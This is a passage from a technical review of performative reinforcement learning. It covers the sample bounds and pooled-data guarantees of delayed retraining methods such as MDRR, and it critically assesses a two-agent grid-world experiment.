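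The result does improve on the 2023 theorem in the ordinary case, where each state-action pair is its own feature. They calculate that the required λ falls by a factor of S^(3/2)/(1 − γ)³, which is about 32,000 for 10 states and γ = 0.9. This is further evidence that much of the size of the earlier constants comes from the method of proof. However, the new result also requires ι_μ to stay below a limit, which is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ for the same numbers if κ = 1 and m = SA, as they assume.

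The smaller constant can't be inserted directly into the theorems for gradual environments, which require a bound on how far the best response moves between any two environments. The linear proof instead bounds each new error by a combination of the last two, and this step assumes the environment responds instantly. Mandal and Radanovic call the gradual model orthogonal to theirs and do not combine the two.

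## Pooling data from several rounds, and the experiments

A platform only observes how users behave under the policy it has deployed, so a recommender that never shows documentaries collects no data on how users respond to them. Rank and colleagues therefore also analyse learners that work from samples. Each sample consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. State-action pairs appear in proportion to the deployed policy's discounted visits to them in the current environment, and the analysis treats the samples as independent.

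### What the deployed policy never tries

Let d̄ be the occupancy measure that the deployed policy really has in the current environment, and d* the best response to that environment. To learn d* from data collected under d̄, the learner needs some data wherever d* goes. The overlap condition is that for some constant B

d*(s, a) ≤ B · d̄(s, a) for every state-action pair.

If the best response visits a pair once on average and the deployed policy visits it 0.1 times, B must be at least 10. Pairs that the best response never visits place no constraint on B. Mandal and colleagues used this condition for an environment that responds at once. The gradual version compares the visits of the best response to round k's environment with a policy's visits in each of the k rounds. DRR needs the condition only for the last round because it uses only that round's data.

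Mandal's 2026 method for mixtures of policies doesn't need B, because the learner can start a run from any state-action pair. That is easy in a simulator, but a platform can't choose the state its users start in.

### Learning from samples

The learner could estimate the rewards and transition probabilities and then solve the penalised problem as before. Instead, Rank and colleagues follow the 2023 paper and build a single function from the samples, using the prices h(s) from the dual problem:

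−(λ/2) Σ d(s, a)² + Σ h(s) ρ(s) + the sample average of [d(s, a)/d̄(s, a)] · [r − h(s) + γh(s′)]/(1 − γ).

The learner looks for the d that maximises this function when the Lagrange multipliers are chosen to minimise it. The multipliers enforce the constraints because, if d gives a state more visits than starts and arrivals allow, raising that state's multiplier lowers the function without limit, so d cannot be the solution. In the 2023 simulations, this max-min approach did better than estimating the environment first when the learner had 500 or 1,000 trajectories (runs through the environment) per round.

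The ratio d/d̄ corrects for how often the deployed policy visits each pair. At γ = 0.9, discounted visits total 10, so a pair with 0.1 discounted visits accounts for about 10 of 1,000 samples. To evaluate a candidate policy with 1 discounted visit to that pair, the learner gives each of those 10 samples a weight of 10. A large B means a few samples can have large weights, which makes the result noisy.

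Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that the theorem for DRR requires at each retraining is

A S³ (B + √A)² / (δ⁴ (1 − γ)⁶ λ²).

The bound contains the fourth power of δ because sampling error affects the maximum through a square root. With m samples, the function has an error proportional to 1/√m, and the maximum of a curved function can shift by the square root of that error. Halving the shift therefore takes 16 times as many samples. For RR the bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)⁴, or 10,000 at ε = 0.9, because its guarantee allows for slow progress in each round, and sampling errors must be smaller than that progress.

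These numbers are as impractical as the bounds on λ. With 10 states, 4 actions, B = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.9, ι = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the full formula gives about 3 billion samples per retraining, even at the enormous λ that the theorem requires.

### Keeping the earlier rounds

Mixed delayed repeated retraining (MDRR), the paper's new method, deploys each policy for k rounds, as DRR does, but trains on samples from all of them. Later rounds count for more, since users have adapted further by then. Each round's share of the training data is v times the previous round's, for some v above 1, so the share of round g is

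(v − 1) v^(g−1) / (vᵏ − 1).

With v = 1.1 and k = 3, the shares are 0.302, 0.332 and 0.366. If each round supplies 1,000 samples, the last round limits the total because it must supply the largest share, 36.6%. The learner can then use 2,735 samples, compared with 1,000 for DRR.

The shares, taken literally, mean 826 samples from the first round, 909 from the second and 1,000 from the third. The paper's selection procedure instead takes 735, 1,000 and 1,000. It can fill an earlier round's quota with later samples because those come from an environment closer to the limit.

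Each sample is weighted using the visit frequencies of its own round. The pooled data therefore represent a blended environment, whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the k rounds, weighted by the rounds' shares. MDRR computes an approximate best response to this environment. Because the blend lags behind the latest environment, pooling introduces some bias while reducing noise. The bias disappears if the policy stops changing, because all k rounds then come from the same fully adapted environment.

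### The guarantee for pooled data

The proof bounds the error after a retraining by the sum of three terms:

next error ≤ sampling error + old-data error + (β/λ) · ι/(1 − ε) · current error.

The sampling error shrinks as the pooled data set grows. The old-data error is at most β/λ times the distance between the blend and the limiting environment. The last term is the same as in the exact analysis of DRR. If λ is of the same order as DRR's, and the number of samples and k are large enough, the theorem guarantees with probability 1 − p that MDRR comes within δ of the stable occupancy measure and stays there. With the constants above, the detailed version of the theorem in the appendix guarantees this within about 20 retrainings.

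The theorem also requires v > 1/ε. After g rounds under a policy, at most εᵍ of the original distance to the limit remains, while the sample shares grow like vᵍ. If vε is above 1, the last rounds contribute most of the old-data error, which then shrinks like εᵏ, as fast as under DRR. If vε is below 1, the first rounds contribute most of the error, which still goes to zero but only like 1/vᵏ. A smaller v therefore need not prevent convergence, but it requires a larger k than the theorem gives.

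What does the learner gain? The pooled data set must be about as large as the one DRR needs from its last round alone. MDRR spreads the requirement over several rounds, and the most it needs from any one of them is a fraction

(v − 1) v^(k−1) / (vᵏ − 1)

of DRR's number. For large k this tends to (v − 1)/v. Since v can be close to 1/ε, the fraction can approach 1 − ε, or a tenth at ε = 0.9. This helps a platform whose users generate a limited amount of data per round. It saves nothing if the platform pays for each sample and can collect as many as it likes, because DRR could skip the early rounds and collect everything in the last.

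A smaller v also means a longer wait. With the same constants and the largest possible change in one round, DRR needs about 113 rounds per policy when it learns from samples. MDRR needs 121 at v = 1.2, with a sixth of the samples per round, and 138 at v = 1.12, with a ninth. (These figures correct a slip in the paper, where a lemma loses a division by 1 − ε. The printed formula gives 22 rounds too few at ε = 0.9.)

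Rank and colleagues add that more data permits a weaker penalty, because the required number of samples is proportional to 1/λ². If the number of samples is what limits λ, having 2.7 times as many allows λ to fall by about 40%.

Another small gap in the proof is that it applies the overlap condition to the best response to the blend, while the stated condition covers only the best response to the last round's environment.

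These guarantees all assume uncorrupted data. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) let an adversary replace a fraction of the rewards and next states. They show that a retraining method that discards outliers still comes close to a stable policy, with an error that grows with the square root of that fraction. Their environment responds immediately, and nobody has extended the result to environments that respond gradually.

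### A grid-world with two agents

Rank and colleagues tested the methods in a grid-world adapted from the 2023 paper. An actor moves across a grid and receives a penalty of 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse one and 0.5 for a hazard. In each cell, the learner proposes a direction, and a second agent either accepts it or overrides it with its own. Overriding adds a penalty of 0.05 for the second agent. The second agent plans with an altered map, on which each cell except the start and goal cells has a 30% chance of being redrawn at random, so the two agents often disagree about where to go. To the learner, the second agent is part of the environment.

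At first the second agent never overrides. In each round it then updates its policy to

w · (response to the learner's current policy) + (1 − w) · (its previous policy).

The response gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to the option's long-run value. As in the population example, w is the share that adapts in each round, and ε corresponds to 1 − w. (One sentence in the paper describes w the other way round, but the equation and the reported results fit this reading.)

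The main comparison used γ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, B = 10, k = 3, v = 1.1 and 1,000 trajectories of at most 50 steps per round, with 20 trials for each method. MDRR settled the fastest of the methods at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.15, although it retrained only a third as often as RR. Its results also varied less between trials.

MDRR again performed best at w = 0.85 and w = 0.95. This surprised Rank and colleagues, who had expected RR to have the advantage when the environment hardly depends on its past. They attribute the result to MDRR training on more samples, which lowers variance enough to outweigh even a large bias from old data.

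But the bias is small in these cases, because MDRR pools only rounds under the same policy, and those rounds are more alike the faster the second agent adapts. The table shows how much of the second agent's response to the current policy is still missing from each method's training data. These values are calculated from the update rule and the 735, 1,000 and 1,000 trajectories that MDRR uses.

| w | RR | DRR | MDRR |
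|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 85% | 61% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 13% | 27% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.01% | 1.4% |

At w = 0.95, MDRR gets 2.7 times as much data as DRR but has a bias of about 1%. Its bias is lower than RR's at every w. Its success at w = 0.95 would be expected if noise is the main obstacle. The 2023 experiments also suggest this, since more trajectories brought the learner closer to the stable point.

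The choice of k and v made little difference. Rank and colleagues tried k = 3, 5 and 10 at v = 1.1, and v from 1.1 to 1.8, and concluded that MDRR is robust to both settings. The result for k is a little puzzling if noise is what matters, because MDRR can use about 2,700 trajectories per retraining at k = 3 and 6,800 at k = 10. Perhaps retraining less often at k = 10 cancels the benefit of the extra data.

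### How much the experiments show

The plots show the distance between the current occupancy measure and the average of the last ten in the same run, after nearly 12,000 deployments. Because this is not the distance to a known stable point, it would be zero even for a method that settled in the wrong place. Rank and colleagues therefore compared returns, found them close once the methods had settled, and attributed the remaining differences to how the second agent's environment was initialised. Similar returns make it unlikely that one method ended up with a much worse policy, but policies with similar returns can still be far from stable.

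A better reason to trust the measure is that if the policy stops changing, the environment approaches its limit and the learner keeps choosing the same policy in response, which is what stability means. But this holds only as far as the learner computes best responses accurately. In the experiments, the learner ran only ten steps of an approximate solver and could not choose an occupancy measure above B times the observed visits. For MDRR, this cap applied to each of the k rounds separately, so it was tighter than for DRR and may itself have steadied the policy. Since the simulator's rules are known, exact retraining could have provided a stable point for comparison.

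The experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. At w = 0.5, the theorem requires v above 2, but the runs used values from 1.1 to 1.8. Since ε is only an upper bound, one could assume ε = 0.95, which permits v = 1.1. But the theorem would then require nearly 200 rounds per policy instead of 3 (for ι = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a largest one-round change of 1). The results are therefore evidence that MDRR works outside the conditions of its guarantee, but they don't test the guarantee itself.

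The second agent probably reacts only weakly to the learner. If two options differ in value by 0.05, the penalty for an override, their probabilities differ by about 5%. Even a difference of 0.5, the penalty for a hazard, makes one option only 1.65 times as likely as the other. With five options, the second agent therefore overrides about four moves in five, largely at random, whatever the learner proposes. The 2023 experiments multiplied the values by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and retraining failed to settle when that constant was 200. Here the constant is 1. The grid-world therefore tests how well the methods work with noise and a slow initial drift, but hardly tests them in an environment that responds strongly.

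MDRR differs from RR both in waiting between retrainings and in pooling data, and the experiments don't separate the two effects. A version of RR that retrains every round on data from the last three rounds would separate them, though that data would come from different policies.

In supervised prediction, such pooling can help even without noise. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on an equal mix of the data from the last two models. Under their assumptions, plain retraining is guaranteed to converge only if a measure of the feedback's strength is below 1, and mixing the data raises this limit to about 1.155. Suppose plain retraining turns an error of 1 into an error of −1.2, so that the errors alternate in sign and grow. If the learner instead responds to the average of the last two errors, errors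 of opposite sign partly cancel, and the swings shrink by about 23% per retraining on average.

Farina and Perdomo retrain on the entire history of samples, which is one way to obtain their stable mixtures. MDRR uses only the samples collected since the last retraining, so it cannot use older ones to damp swings from one policy to the next.
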